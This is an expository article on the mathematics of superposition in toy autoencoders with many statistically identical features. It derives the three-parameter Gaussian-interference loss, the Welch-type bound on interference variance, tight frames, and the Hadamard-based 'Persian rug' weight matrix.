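# Symmetry-based solutions of superposition models with very many features

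## The autoencoder, its sparse data and the meaning of permutation symmetry

A neural network passes its input through successive layers, and the state of each layer is a list of numbers, one per neuron. Researchers who study network internals often describe this list as a sum of features. A feature is a property of the input, such as the mention of a dog, that the network represents as a direction in the space of possible lists. A layer of m neurons has room for only m directions at right angles to one another. In superposition, the layer represents more than m features by using directions that overlap. This can work because most features are absent from most inputs, so two overlapping features seldom occur together.

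Superposition is hard to study in a full language model, where nobody has a list of the true features. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, therefore built a miniature whose features they had made themselves. It is an autoencoder, a network that has to reproduce its own input, and it squeezes that input through a layer narrower than the input. Small versions of it arrange their features in regular polytopes. Very large versions turn out to be simpler, provided that all features are statistically alike. Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024), in *The Persian Rug*, found that the average error then depends on three numbers and hardly at all on the individual weights. (The title refers to the carpet-like pattern of an artificial weight matrix that matches the trained ones.)

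### The network and its data

The input is a vector x of n numbers. Each coordinate x_i is one feature, and it is zero when the feature is absent. A matrix W_in with m rows and n columns compresses x into m numbers, with m smaller than n. A second matrix W_out expands these back to n numbers, and the network adds a constant b_i, the bias, to each. Last comes the ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers by zero and leaves the others alone:

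x̂ = ReLU(W_out W_in x + b)

Training adjusts the two matrices and the biases to minimize the squared error ‖x − x̂‖², averaged over random inputs. The two matrices affect the output only through their product, the effective matrix W = W_out W_in. Its entry W_ij sets how strongly input feature j feeds output i. Perfect copying would require W to be the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. But W_in reduces the input to m numbers, so the rank of W (the number of independent directions in its output) is at most m. The identity has rank n, so W cannot equal it when m < n.

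Each feature has the value x_i = c_i u_i, where c_i is a Bernoulli variable that equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, u_i is uniform between 0 and 1, and all these variables are independent. On average, np features are active in an input, and each feature has mean p/2 and variance p/3 − p²/4. Elhage and colleagues call the uniform distribution an arbitrary choice and think an exponential or a power law would be equally natural. They also let some features count for more in the error, whereas the symmetric case gives every feature the same weight.

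*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) and *Emergent phases of superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) draw the active values from 0 to 2 instead. This only changes the units, because doubling the inputs and biases while keeping W fixed doubles the output and quadruples every squared error.

In the tied variant of the network, W_out is the transpose of W_in. Column i of W_in is then the direction of feature i, the diagonal entry W_ii is the squared length of that direction, and W_ij is the inner product of directions i and j. Elhage and colleagues use this variant mainly because it leaves no doubt about which direction belongs to which feature. Cowsik and colleagues train the two matrices separately. Their untied network can realise every W of rank at most m, whereas the tied one can realise only those that are symmetric and have no negative eigenvalues.

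### Three features in two dimensions

With n = 3, m = 2 and tied weights, let the three directions be unit vectors at 120° to each other, so that each pair has inner product −1/2. If only the first feature is active, with value t > 0, the three outputs before the ReLU are t, −t/2 and −t/2. The ReLU sets the two negative outputs to zero, so the network recovers its input exactly.

When two features are active, both with value 1, each reduces the other's output. The outputs are 1/2, 1/2 and 0, so the right features appear at half their size. If all three are equally active, their directions cancel and the compressed vector is zero, just as it is for an empty input. More generally, adding the same amount to all three features leaves the compressed vector unchanged. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with colours. If the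 features are red, green and blue, a dark red (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon (1, 2/3, 2/3) have the same compressed vector, so no decoder can tell them apart. These problems arise only when at least two features are active, which at p = 0.05 is true of about one in twenty non-empty inputs.

All the interference in this triangle is negative, so the ReLU can remove it without a bias. With more than 2m directions in m dimensions, some pair must overlap positively, and removing that interference takes a negative bias. For example, if the triangle's directions are moved to 0°, 80° and 220°, the first two have inner product 0.17. When only the first feature is active, with value 1, the ReLU lets an interference of 0.17 through to the second output. A bias of −0.17 reduces this to zero, but it also lowers the first output from 1 to 0.83. Multiplying the effective matrix and the bias by 1.21 restores the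 first output to 1, but weaker features are still distorted, with a value of 0.3 coming back as about 0.15 and any value below 0.17 as zero.

The same steps work on a larger scale. Ivanitskiy and colleagues show an input with 6 of 50 features active, each with value 1, in a layer of width 25. Multiplying by W blurs the input, but every active feature stays above 6/7 and no inactive feature does. Subtracting 6/7, applying the ReLU and multiplying by 7/3 nearly recovers the original input.

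### What a linear network can do

The benchmark for all of this is the same network without its ReLU. The bias of a linear network takes care of the mean of each feature, so only the variance is left to explain. Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019), in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, recall the classical answer, the Eckart–Young theorem: the best W projects the data onto the m directions of greatest variance, as principal component analysis does. For a projection P and data with covariance matrix Σ, the error is tr[(I − P)Σ], in the form that *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) uses. Equal, independent features have no direction of greatest variance. Σ is the variance of one feature times the identity, every projection of rank m does equally well, and the error per feature is

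L_linear = (1 − ρ)(p/3 − p²/4), with ρ = m/n.

The compression ratio ρ is the width available per feature. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) shows that a linear network with tied weights and mean-zero features can remove at most a fraction ρ of the error left by an all-zero output. A matrix W with eigenvalues λ reduces that error by the variance times the sum of 2λ − λ². Each term of the sum is at most 1, and at most m terms are nonzero. A linear network with a tenth as many hidden dimensions as features therefore removes at most a tenth of the error, however rare the features are.

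Because of this tie between projections, squared error does not determine whether an optimal linear network treats all features equally. One optimal network copies m features perfectly and ignores the rest. Another has ρ in every diagonal entry of W, so it returns every feature at a fraction ρ of its size, plus interference. Shrinkage then contributes an error of (1 − ρ)² times the variance and interference contributes ρ(1 − ρ) times the variance. These add up to 1 − ρ times the variance, the same as for the first network.

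Guo and colleagues calculate that restoring the ReLU leaves the error of the policy of favouritism unchanged. The policy still reproduces m features exactly and outputs the mean for each of the others. But it is no longer optimal when features are rare. They take one neglected feature and point it opposite to a feature that has a dimension to itself, so that the pair fails only when both are active. For values uniform on [0, 1], this removes p/3 − p²/4 of error and adds p²/3, so it lowers the total whenever p is below 4/7. For rare features, the reduction is of order p and the increase is of order p². No linear decoder can exploit this. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through an example with two opposed features in one dimension, where the best linear readout explains half the variance of each at every p.

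The linear case also shows that tying does not increase the error, because the best W is an orthogonal projection, which is already symmetric. *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA* (2026) makes this point for a layer of width one. In a seemingly contradictory result, Shi and colleagues find that for directions of length one spread evenly over the space, a tied linear readout has 1/ρ times the error of the best untied one. The results differ because length one forces every diagonal entry of W to be 1, while the linear optimum needs ρ. If training can shorten the directions to length √ρ, the two errors become equal.

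### Notation

Papers on this model and its relatives use conflicting notation, so the table translates the symbols for the main quantities. Some of the models also differ. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner replace the ReLU with an odd power and drop the bias, and Ivanitskiy and colleagues let an active feature take only the value 1.

| Source | Features, n | Width, m | Activation probability, p | Effective matrix, W | Value when active |
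|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elhage and colleagues | n | m | 1 − S | WᵀW | uniform on [0, 1] |
| Cowsik and colleagues | n_s | n_d | p | W | uniform on [0, 1] |
| Liu and colleagues | n | m | p_i | WWᵀ | uniform on [0, 2] |
| Guo and colleagues | n | m | p_i | WᵀW | uniform on [0, 2] |
| Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner | n | d | p | A = WᵀW | symmetric about zero |
| Ivanitskiy and colleagues | n | d | p | WᵀW | 1 |
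| Shi and colleagues | d | m | p | M = VᵀW | not fixed |

The letter r can be confusing because Cowsik and colleagues use it for the compression ratio ρ, while Guo and colleagues use it for the number of features that get a direction of appreciable length. Liu and colleagues write the mean number of active features, np, as E, and Guo and colleagues write it as Ē.

### Exact and statistical symmetry

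Data are permutation symmetric when relabelling the features leaves their joint distribution unchanged. This holds for independent features with the same p and the same distribution of values. Relabelling the features in a trained network, in both W and b, then yields another network with the same error. The best network may still change under relabelling. For example, the linear network that copies its first m features and ignores the others is optimal, but it treats features differently.

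If W is exactly symmetric, all its diagonal entries are equal and all its off-diagonal entries are equal, so W = αI + βJ, where J is the matrix of ones. Such a matrix multiplies every vector whose coordinates sum to zero by α. These vectors form a space of dimension n − 1, so W has rank at least n − 1 unless α is zero. If the hidden layer has fewer than n − 1 dimensions, α must be zero, and every output then receives the same sum of all the inputs, which doesn't show which features were active. An exactly symmetric W can therefore compress the features and still recover them only when m = n − 1, as in the triangle above. Elhage and colleagues describe the general case, in which the network leaves out only the direction (1, 1, …, 1) and the features form a regular simplex, as in some sense the "minimal possible superposition".

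For real compression the symmetry has to be looser. Write a for the common value of the diagonal entries, the gain, and b for the common bias, if there are such common values. Output i is then

x̂_i = ReLU(a(x_i + ν_i) + b), where ν_i = (1/a) Σ_{j≠i} W_ij x_j.

The term ν_i is the interference from other features, divided by the gain, and σ² is its variance. Under statistical permutation symmetry, the rows of W have different entries but share the same a, b and σ². Cowsik and colleagues also require that no small group of entries dominate a row, so that ν_i follows a Gaussian distribution. Its mean need not be zero, since the bias can absorb it. A network that represents some features and not others doesn't meet the definition, because it has two kinds of row.

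### The large-system limit

Statistical symmetry can hold only approximately in a finite network, but the approximation improves as the network grows. In the large-system limit, n and m increase without bound while ρ and p stay fixed, so the mean number of active features, np, also grows. At p = 0.05, a network with 20 features has one active feature on average. A network with 8,192 features, a size that Cowsik and colleagues trained, has about 410, so each output receives interference from hundreds of features. When the directions have length one and spread evenly, a typical squared overlap is of order 1/m. The sum over np active features therefore has a variance of order np/m = p/ρ, which does not change as the network grows. The interference is then a sum of many small independent contributions with a fixed total variance, which meets the standard conditions for a Gaussian distribution.

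Physicists call this the thermodynamic limit, and they expect systems to become simpler to describe there. The pressure of a gas, for example, depends on its density and temperature and not on where each molecule is, because the relative fluctuations shrink as the number of molecules grows. Cowsik and colleagues borrow this idea and its vocabulary, treating a, b and σ as macroscopic variables and the individual off-diagonal entries of W as microscopic detail. The analogy is a good reason to look for such a solution, but it doesn't prove that training will produce one, since a network reaches its weights by gradient descent and not by the collisions that bring a gas to equilibrium.

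Other limits of the same model behave differently. If n stays fixed while p goes to zero, as in part of the analysis by Elhage and colleagues, almost every nonempty input has a single active feature. The interference is then one overlap rather than a sum of many, so the exact angles between directions matter. Guo and colleagues take np and m to be large but far smaller than n, which sends ρ towards zero.

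Whether the symmetric solution describes real training is partly an empirical question. Large networks trained on equal features might reach this solution, or they might do better by neglecting some of the features. The features of a language differ in frequency and tend to occur together, so language data lack the symmetry that the argument assumes.

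## How the loss comes to depend on three numbers

In a network with 8,192 features, the effective matrix W has 67 million entries, and in principle the loss depends on all of them. Cowsik and colleagues reduce these to three numbers in two steps. They first use the central limit theorem to replace each row of W with three numbers, which works when enough features are active at once. They then use statistical symmetry to make those numbers the same in every row, a step based on what they saw in trained networks rather than on a theorem.

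### From a row of weights to a Gaussian variable

Recall the form of output i when every diagonal entry equals the gain a:

x̂_i = ReLU(a(x_i + ν_i) + b_i), with ν_i = (1/a) Σ_{j≠i} W_ij x_j.

Dividing the sum by a puts the interference in the units of the feature, so an interference of 0.2 changes the output as much as an increase of 0.2 in x_i would.

Over random inputs, ν_i is a sum of n − 1 independent terms, because the features are independent. The sum leaves out x_i, so ν_i is independent of x_i as well. (With correlated features this would fail, since the interference would carry information about whether feature i is active.) Adding up the means and variances of the n − 1 terms gives

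μ_i = (p/2a) Σ_{j≠i} W_ij and σ_i² = (1/a²)(p/3 − p²/4) Σ_{j≠i} W_ij².

When many terms contribute and no small group of them dominates, the central limit theorem makes ν_i approximately Gaussian. A Gaussian's mean and variance determine its distribution, so the off-diagonal entries of a row matter only through their sum and sum of squares.

The sum drops out too, because the bias can absorb the mean. Cowsik and colleagues therefore treat ν_i as having mean zero, and b now stands for the shifted bias b_i + aμ_i. The shift is usually small. Guo and colleagues trained networks with directions of equal length and found that the average overlap between two features was −1/(n − 1), relative to the squared length. One feature's overlaps with all the others then sum to −1, and for values uniform on [0, 1] the mean interference is −p/2, or −0.005 at p = 0.01.

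### Why interference acts as noise

ν_i acts as noise, even though it can be calculated from x and W, because output i depends only on the sum x_i + ν_i. Suppose this sum is 0.5. The feature may be active with value 0.5 and no interference, active with value 0.3 and interference of 0.2, or absent with interference of 0.5. The output is the same in all these cases, so at best it is a guess that is good on average.

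The accuracy of the best possible guess depends on p and σ. When p = 0.01 and σ = 0.2, absent features outnumber active ones by 99 to 1, and by Bayes' rule a feature with x_i + ν_i = 0.5 has only about a 10% chance of being active. A decoder that returned 0.5 whenever it received 0.5 would therefore be wrong about nine times out of ten. At 0.8, the chance that the feature is active rises to 93%. Cowsik and colleagues conclude more generally that deterministic but complicated correlations act like noise on a decoder with little computing capacity.

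Engineers had used the same idea in compressed sensing, the recovery of a sparse signal from fewer measurements than it has coordinates. In *Message Passing Algorithms for Compressed Sensing*, Donoho, Maleki and Montanari (2009) first multiply the measurements by the transpose of the measurement matrix. This gives the signal plus a disturbance at each coordinate from all the others, which they model as Gaussian and compare to interference between channels in digital communications. If the signal has no negative values, they then subtract a threshold and set negative results to zero, which is a ReLU with a negative bias.

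The autoencoder stops here, but the algorithm of Donoho and colleagues uses its first estimate to work out how much interference remains, subtracts that, and repeats. The remaining interference comes only from errors in the estimate, so it shrinks from round to round, and for a sparse enough signal the error goes to zero. The measurements therefore contain enough information to remove the interference, but a decoder that treats each output separately can't use it.

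Stopping after one round makes the theory easier, because in later rounds the estimate depends on the measurement matrix and the interference no longer behaves like fresh Gaussian noise. Donoho and colleagues report that the Gaussian calculation gives wrong predictions for ordinary iterative thresholding but becomes accurate when they add a correction term to the algorithm. The autoencoder doesn't need this correction, because training has fixed its weights before a new input arrives.

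### The scalar loss

With x = cu as before and ν Gaussian with mean zero and variance σ², the mean squared error per feature is

L(a, b, σ) = E[(x − ReLU(a(x + ν) + b))²].

The n outputs are all computed from the same m hidden numbers, so the interference at one output is correlated with the interference at another. This correlation does not affect the loss, because the loss sums one error per output, and the expected value of a sum is the same whether or not its terms are correlated.

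A feature is absent with probability 1 − p and active with probability p, so the loss splits into

L = (1 − p) L_off + p L_on,

L_off = E[ReLU(aν + b)²],

L_on = E[(u − ReLU(a(u + ν) + b))²].

L_off penalises any output for a feature that is absent. Such an output occurs only when the interference exceeds the threshold −b/a. If t is this threshold in units of σ, the Gaussian integral gives

L_off = a²σ²[(1 + t²)Φ(−t) − tφ(t)],

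where Φ and φ are the distribution function and the density of a standard Gaussian. The bracket equals 1/2 at t = 0 and 0.0058 at t = 2, so a moderately negative bias removes nearly all of this error.

L_on penalises errors in reconstructing active features. When the ReLU rarely sets these features to zero, L_on is close to E[((1 − a)u − b)²] + a²σ². The first term is the distortion caused by the gain and bias alone. The second is the interference, which no choice of bias can remove. An active feature that the ReLU sets to zero contributes its squared value, u².

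The table shows how the two parts trade off for different gains and biases. The errors come from the formulas, again with p = 0.01 and σ = 0.2, and are in thousandths.

| Gain a | Bias b | (1 − p) L_off | p L_on | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (output always zero) | 0 | 0 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| 1 | 0 | 19.80 | 0.36 | 20.16 |
| 1 | −0.40 | 0.23 | 1.25 | 1.48 |
| 1.28 | −0.51 | 0.37 | 1.01 | 1.39 |

A network with gain 1 and no bias has six times the loss of one that ignores its input. Its error on active features is small, but it also produces small nonzero outputs for absent features, and there are 99 of those for each active one. A bias of −0.4, or two standard deviations of the interference, cuts the loss from this leakage by a factor of 86. It also subtracts 0.4 from every active feature and sets many weak ones to zero, so L_on more than triples. The total loss still falls, because L_on has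 a weight of only 0.01.

The last row of the table uses the best gain for a threshold of two standard deviations. Cowsik and colleagues point out that a positive gain can move outside the ReLU. If R = ReLU(x + ν + b/a), the output is aR, the loss is quadratic in a, and ordinary linear regression gives the best gain as

a = E[xR] / E[R²].

For a given σ, only the threshold then needs a numerical search. The minimum is shallow in this example. Raising the threshold from 2 to 2.5 standard deviations brings the best gain to 1.72 and lowers the loss only from 0.00139 to 0.00137.

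The network can set a and b freely, but its width limits how small σ can be. Cowsik and colleagues assume that the loss, with the best choice of a and b, increases with σ. This is certain if the decoder is the best possible function of x + ν, because a decoder that received a less noisy number could add noise itself and do at least as well as before. A ReLU cannot add noise, so this argument does not apply to it, and the claim is then a very plausible assumption.

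### When is the interference close to Gaussian?

The central limit theorem needs the interference to have many comparable terms. To check this, Cowsik and colleagues calculate for every row of W

Λ_i = Σ_{j≠i} |W_ij|³ / (Σ_{j≠i} W_ij²)^{3/2}

and report the largest value, Λ. If k off-diagonal entries in a row have the same size and the rest are zero, Λ_i is 1/√k. One can therefore read 1/Λ_i² as the effective number of features that interfere with feature i. The smallest possible value, for weights spread evenly over the row, is 1/√(n − 1).

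This statistic uses the weights alone. The terms of the interference are products W_ij x_j, however, and most of the x_j are zero. The quantity in Lyapunov's version of the central limit theorem includes them. It is the sum of the third absolute moments of the terms about their means, divided by the 3/2 power of the total variance, and the theorem requires this ratio to go to zero. When p is small, x_j has a third absolute moment of about p/4 and a variance of about p/3, so the ratio for row i is

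Λ_i (p/4) / (p/3)^{3/2} ≈ 1.3 Λ_i/√p.

For evenly spread weights, the Lyapunov ratio is 1.3/√(np), so the number of features that could interfere matters less than the number that are active. In the large-system limit, p stays fixed and 1.3/√p is constant, so the theorem only requires Λ to go to zero. In a finite network with rare features, however, the Lyapunov ratio may be large even when Λ is small.

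The constant 1.3 applies to uniformly distributed values. It would be 1 if every active feature had the same value and 2.1 if the values were exponentially distributed. The spread of the weights matters similarly. If the off-diagonal entries follow a Gaussian distribution instead of all having the same size, Λ_i and the ratio are larger by a factor of 1.6.

With p = 0.01 and evenly spread weights, an input has 1.3 active features on average at n = 128, and the ratio is about 1.15. At n = 8,192 it has 82, and the ratio is about 0.14. By the Berry–Esseen theorem, the Gaussian approximation misstates the probability of exceeding any given level by at most 0.56 times the ratio, for independent terms of unequal size (Pinelis, 2013, *On the nonuniform Berry–Esseen bound*). This bound is 0.08 for the large network but 0.64 for the small one, which is too weak to be useful.

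For the small network, a direct calculation shows that the Gaussian approximation is bad, which a weak bound alone cannot show. With probability 0.99¹²⁷, or 28%, none of the other 127 features is active, and the interference is exactly zero before the shift of the mean. Its distribution function therefore has a jump of 0.28. A Gaussian distribution function is continuous, so it must differ from the true one by at least 0.14 on one side of the jump. In the large network, the chance that no other feature is active is below 10⁻³⁵.

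Even an error of 0.08 could matter, because L_off depends on the upper tail of the interference. A Gaussian variable exceeds two standard deviations with probability 0.023, which is less than the error the theorem allows. Some versions of the theorem have bounds that shrink further out in the tail, but Pinelis puts the best established constant at about 32, which gives a bound of 0.5 at two standard deviations for the large network.

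The tail does not affect the loss in the limit. The squared error grows no faster than ν², and the variance of ν converges to that of its Gaussian limit. Together with the central limit theorem, these facts imply that the loss converges to its Gaussian value.

For large finite networks, theorems on moderate deviations describe the tail more closely. *Refined Cramér-type moderate deviations* is the relevant kind of result:

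 for a sum of n identical terms, this 2026 paper on Stein's method under dependence gives the ratio of the true tail probability to the Gaussian one, with a leading correction that grows as t³/√n in the exponent. For independent terms of unequal size, *Cramér Type Moderate Deviations for Random Fields* (2019) gives the leading coefficient as one sixth of the summed third cumulants, suitably scaled. At a threshold of t standard deviations the ratio is then roughly exp(γt³/6), where γ is the skewness of the interference.

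The absolute value of the skewness can't exceed the Lyapunov ratio. The skewness reaches about 0.14 in the large network if all off-diagonal weights are equal and positive. The Gaussian formula then understates the tail by a factor of 1.2 at two standard deviations and 1.9 at three. If positive and negative weights balance, their cubes cancel and the skewness correction disappears.

Trained weights do not balance exactly. For networks with n = 10,000, ten active features on average and directions of equal length, Guo and colleagues reconstructed the interference by drawing ten of the measured overlaps at random, multiplying each by a random feature value and adding up the products. In narrow networks the result was close to Gaussian. In wider ones it had negative skewness, with a thinner upper tail than a Gaussian of the same variance. Their explanation is that the variance had already reached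 its minimum, so training could lower the loss further only by changing the shape of the distribution, and only the upper tail passes through the ReLU. With untrained random directions, the interference was very close to Gaussian.

As a result, the Gaussian formula slightly overestimates the loss of these networks. When Guo and colleagues replaced the Gaussian in the formula with the reconstructed distribution, the predicted loss matched that of the trained networks. Treating interference as random noise independent of the signal was therefore accurate, and the error came from assuming its distribution was Gaussian. With only ten active features, the Lyapunov ratio is at least 0.4, so the distribution can be visibly skewed. The discrepancy disappears when np is large but still much smaller than n.

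### Which details of the weights matter

When the Gaussian step holds, a row's loss does not depend on which features interfere with feature i or which overlaps are positive. Any other row with the same gain, shifted bias and sum of squares has the same loss, provided its entries are also well spread. In a network of any size, the loss also does not depend on how W splits into W_in and W_out.

The spread of the entries matters. Elhage and colleagues found that features in small networks often interfere with only a few others. If features form opposed pairs, each row has a single nonzero off-diagonal entry and Λ equals 1 however large n is, so the loss depends on the exact overlap. The rank of W, which is at most m, also constrains the off-diagonal entries jointly across rows and keeps σ from being zero.

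The loss per feature is the average of L(a_i, b_i, σ_i) over all n rows, so it depends on 3n numbers if the rows differ. Statistical symmetry reduces these to three: a, b and σ. The symmetry needs to hold only approximately. At the best a and b, the loss is flat to first order, so a small deviation ε in a row's gain or bias raises the loss only by an amount of order ε². Small differences in σ_i² affect the loss to leading order only through the average of σ_i².

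None of this proves that the best network has equal rows. Cowsik and colleagues observed the symmetry in large trained networks and then assumed it when writing the loss. They also suggest that the Gaussian simplification explains why the symmetry emerges, but a loss that ignores how weights are arranged within a row could still be lowest when the rows differ. For example, the network might do better by giving some features a large gain and little interference while leaving others out. Guo and colleagues found that sufficiently narrow networks do this even when all features are equal. The scalar formula still gives the loss of a symmetric network, even if an asymmetric one would do better.

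## Weights that reach the least possible interference

Cowsik and colleagues prove how the width of the hidden layer limits the interference variance σ². For any effective matrix W of rank at most m, the variance averaged over the n outputs satisfies

σ² ≥ (p/3 − p²/4)(1/ρ − 1).

They also construct a matrix that reaches this bound. Under their assumption that the loss increases with σ, the best symmetric network has the smallest σ the bound allows. When a and b are optimal, that network's loss depends only on p and ρ.

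Low interference requires many hidden dimensions. At p = 0.01, a network with 8,192 features needs at least 626 hidden dimensions to reduce σ to 0.2, and at least 2,037 to reduce it to 0.1.

### Why a narrow layer forces interference

The proof starts by dividing each row of W by its diagonal entry. This makes every diagonal entry 1 and leaves the rank unchanged. The off-diagonal entries in row i are then the weights of the other features in ν_i. Each feature has variance p/3 − p²/4, so the average interference variance is this number times (1/n) Σ_{i≠j} W_ij². The rest of the proof shows that this sum of squares can't be small.

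W has n ones on its diagonal, so its trace is n. The trace is also the sum of the eigenvalues, and at most m of these are nonzero because W has rank at most m. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the squares of the eigenvalues therefore add up to at least n²/m, with equality when m eigenvalues equal n/m and the rest are zero.

If W is symmetric, the sum of its squared entries equals the sum of its squared eigenvalues, and the proof is nearly complete. In an untied network, W may not be symmetric and its eigenvalues may be complex. Cowsik and colleagues handle this case with the Schur decomposition W = QUQ†, in which Q is unitary and U is upper triangular with the eigenvalues λ_k on its diagonal. Unitary factors leave the sum of squared magnitudes unchanged, so

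Σ_{i,j} W_ij² = Σ_{i,j} |U_ij|² ≥ Σ_k |λ_k|² ≥ n²/m.

The n diagonal entries are all 1, so subtracting their squares leaves at least n²/m − n = n(1/ρ − 1) for the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries. Dividing by n and multiplying by the variance of a feature gives the bound. Three directions at 120° in a plane meet it exactly. Their six off-diagonal entries are each −1/2, so the squares add up to 1.5, which equals 3(3/2 − 1).

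Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, prove the same inequality using singular values instead of eigenvalues. They use the triangle to show why the division by the gain matters. Shrinking the three rows of W to 1/10, 1/20 and 1/20 of their size leaves the interference as large as before relative to the signal, because the gains shrink by the same factors. Without the division, the largest off-diagonal entry would be only 1/20 and would seem to beat the bound.

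The bound applies to the average over outputs, so a single output can do better at the expense of others. Suppose 1,000 features share 100 dimensions. The squared off-diagonal entries in each row then sum to at least 9 on average. If 50 features each get their own dimension, they have no interference, but the other 950 share 50 dimensions, and the sum for their rows is at least 18 on average. This raises the minimum average over all features to 17.1. Favouring some features could still lower the loss, because the loss is not proportional to the variance.

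### Equality and tight frames

For tied weights the inequality is half a century old. As Datta, Howard and Cochran recount in *Geometry of the Welch Bounds* (2009), L. R. Welch published it in 1974 for the design of signals that share a communication system, where overlap between two signals means crosstalk between two channels. Welch considered n unit vectors f_i in m dimensions, with n > m, and showed that

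Σ_{i,j} ⟨f_i, f_j⟩² ≥ n²/m.

The largest squared overlap must be at least as large as the average one, so some pair of vectors has

⟨f_i, f_j⟩² ≥ (n − m)/(m(n − 1)).

Datta and colleagues prove the result for the sum by applying the symmetric half of the argument above to the matrix of inner products. Ivanitskiy and colleagues note that frame theorists call the sum with separate encoding and decoding vectors the cross frame potential.

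A matrix reaches the bound only if both inequalities in the Schur argument are equalities. U then has no entries above its diagonal, and W has exactly m nonzero eigenvalues, all equal to n/m. This means that

W = (1/ρ)P,

where P is an orthogonal projection of rank m and all its diagonal entries equal ρ. Such a W is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, so a tied network can realise it. Training the two matrices separately gives no further reduction in variance.

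Equality also explains part of the statistical symmetry. A projection satisfies P² = P, so the squares in row i of P add up to P_ii = ρ. The squares in every row of W then add up to 1/ρ, and every output has the same interference variance. A common gain and the lowest possible average variance therefore imply equal variances, so we don't need to assume them.

Every projection of rank m was optimal in the linear network, but here only those with a constant diagonal reach the bound. This network also multiplies the projection P by a larger factor. With gain a, it uses (a/ρ)P, whereas the linear network uses P itself and has gain ρ.

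In terms of directions, W = FᵀF for a matrix F with m rows, whose n columns f_i have length one. Equality in the bound means FFᵀ = (1/ρ)I, or

Σ_i ⟨v, f_i⟩² = ‖v‖²/ρ for every vector v in the hidden space.

The features' squared projections onto v add up to the same total whichever way v points. Vectors with this property form a tight frame, or an equal-norm tight frame if they also have equal length. *Low coherence unit norm tight frames* (2018) gives the corresponding theorem: unit vectors minimise the sum of their squared overlaps, which it calls the frame potential, exactly when they form a tight frame. Datta and colleagues show that meeting Welch's bound on the largest overlap also requires all overlaps to have the same size, which is possible only for certain pairs of n and m. The symmetric solution doesn't need equal overlaps, because the interference variance depends only on the sum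 of their squares.

In an untied network, the encoding directions need not form a tight frame. If A is any invertible m × m matrix, encoding with AF and decoding with FᵀA⁻¹ gives the same W. Borobia and colleagues state the condition in terms of leverage. They pair an encoding matrix Φ with its pseudoinverse Φ⁺, rescaled so that each feature has gain one, which is the linear decoder with the least interference for that Φ. The leverage of feature i is the i-th diagonal entry of the projection Φ⁺Φ. The leverages add up to m, and the excess over the bound measures how unequal they are, reaching zero when each leverage is m/n.

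Random directions come close to this condition without any training. Borobia and colleagues drew seven random Gaussian matrices of various shapes and found that, with the best linear decoder, their mean squared interference was at most 0.05% above the bound. A tied decoder also does fairly well, because independent random unit vectors have a mean squared overlap of 1/m. Their interference variance is therefore about 1/(1 − ρ) times the minimum, or 11% above it at ρ = 0.1. A trained network near the bound need not have an unusual arrangement, since most unstructured arrangements are nearly as good when the layer is narrow.

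### The Persian rug matrix

Cowsik and colleagues wanted explicit weights that reach the bound exactly, and built them from a Hadamard matrix. This is a square matrix with entries +1 and −1 whose rows are all at right angles to one another. When n is a power of two, one can write it down directly. Number the rows and columns from 0 to n − 1 in binary, and let

H_ij = +1 if i and j share an even number of ones, and −1 if they share an odd number.

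For example, 3 is 011 and 6 is 110. They have a one in common only in the middle position, so H_36 = −1. The next step is to choose a set S of m columns and form

R_ij = (1/m) Σ_{k∈S} H_ik H_jk.

R = (1/m) H_S H_Sᵀ, where H_S is the matrix of chosen columns. Each diagonal entry of R is an average of m terms (±1)², so it equals 1. The columns are orthogonal and have squared length n, so H_Sᵀ H_S = nI and R² = (n/m)R. R is therefore 1/ρ times a projection of rank m, and it reaches the bound for every choice of S.

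Cowsik and colleagues' printed formula for H has "exclusive or" where the standard definition has "and". The exclusive-or of two binary numbers has a one wherever their digits differ. Taken literally, the printed formula gives H_ij = s_i s_j, where s_i is +1 if i has an even number of ones and −1 if it has an odd number. That matrix has rank one, and every entry of R would be +1 or −1. The proof that R reaches the bound needs orthogonal rows, so they must have meant the standard definition.

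The case n = 8, m = 4 is small enough to work out by hand. The table shows columns 1 to 4 of H. Dividing the four ±1 entries in a row by 2 gives the unit vector for that feature.

| Feature | In binary | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Overlap with feature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | + | + | + | + | 1 |
| 1 | 001 | − | + | − | + | 0 |
| 2 | 010 | + | − | − | + | 0 |
| 3 | 011 | − | − | + | + | 0 |
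| 4 | 100 | + | + | + | − | 1/2 |
| 5 | 101 | − | + | − | − | −1/2 |
| 6 | 110 | + | − | − | − | −1/2 |
| 7 | 111 | − | − | + | − | −1/2 |

Feature 0 has four nonzero overlaps with the others, each of size 1/2, so their squares add up to 1. The bound requires this sum to be at least 1/ρ − 1, which is also 1.

The remaining rows of R follow from the first. If i and k share an odd number of ones, and so do j and k, the two signs cancel in the product H_ik H_jk. The product is −1 only when exactly one of these counts is odd, which is the rule for the entry of H in row i ⊕ j and column k, where ⊕ is the exclusive-or. Hence

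R_ij = (1/m) Σ_{k∈S} H_{i⊕j, k},

and R_ij depends on i and j only through i ⊕ j. Features 3 and 6, for instance, have 3 ⊕ 6 = 5, so their overlap equals that of features 0 and 5, which is −1/2. Multiplying their two rows in the table confirms this.

As j runs over all features, i ⊕ j takes every value from 0 to n − 1 once, so each row of R is a rearrangement of the first row. The rows have the same sum, the same sum of squares and the same value of every other statistic that ignores order, so all outputs have the same interference distribution even at finite n. R is also exactly unchanged by n of the n! relabellings of the features, the ones that replace every i by i ⊕ c for a fixed c. These are enough to make all features equivalent, because for any two features, one of these relabellings takes the first to the second.

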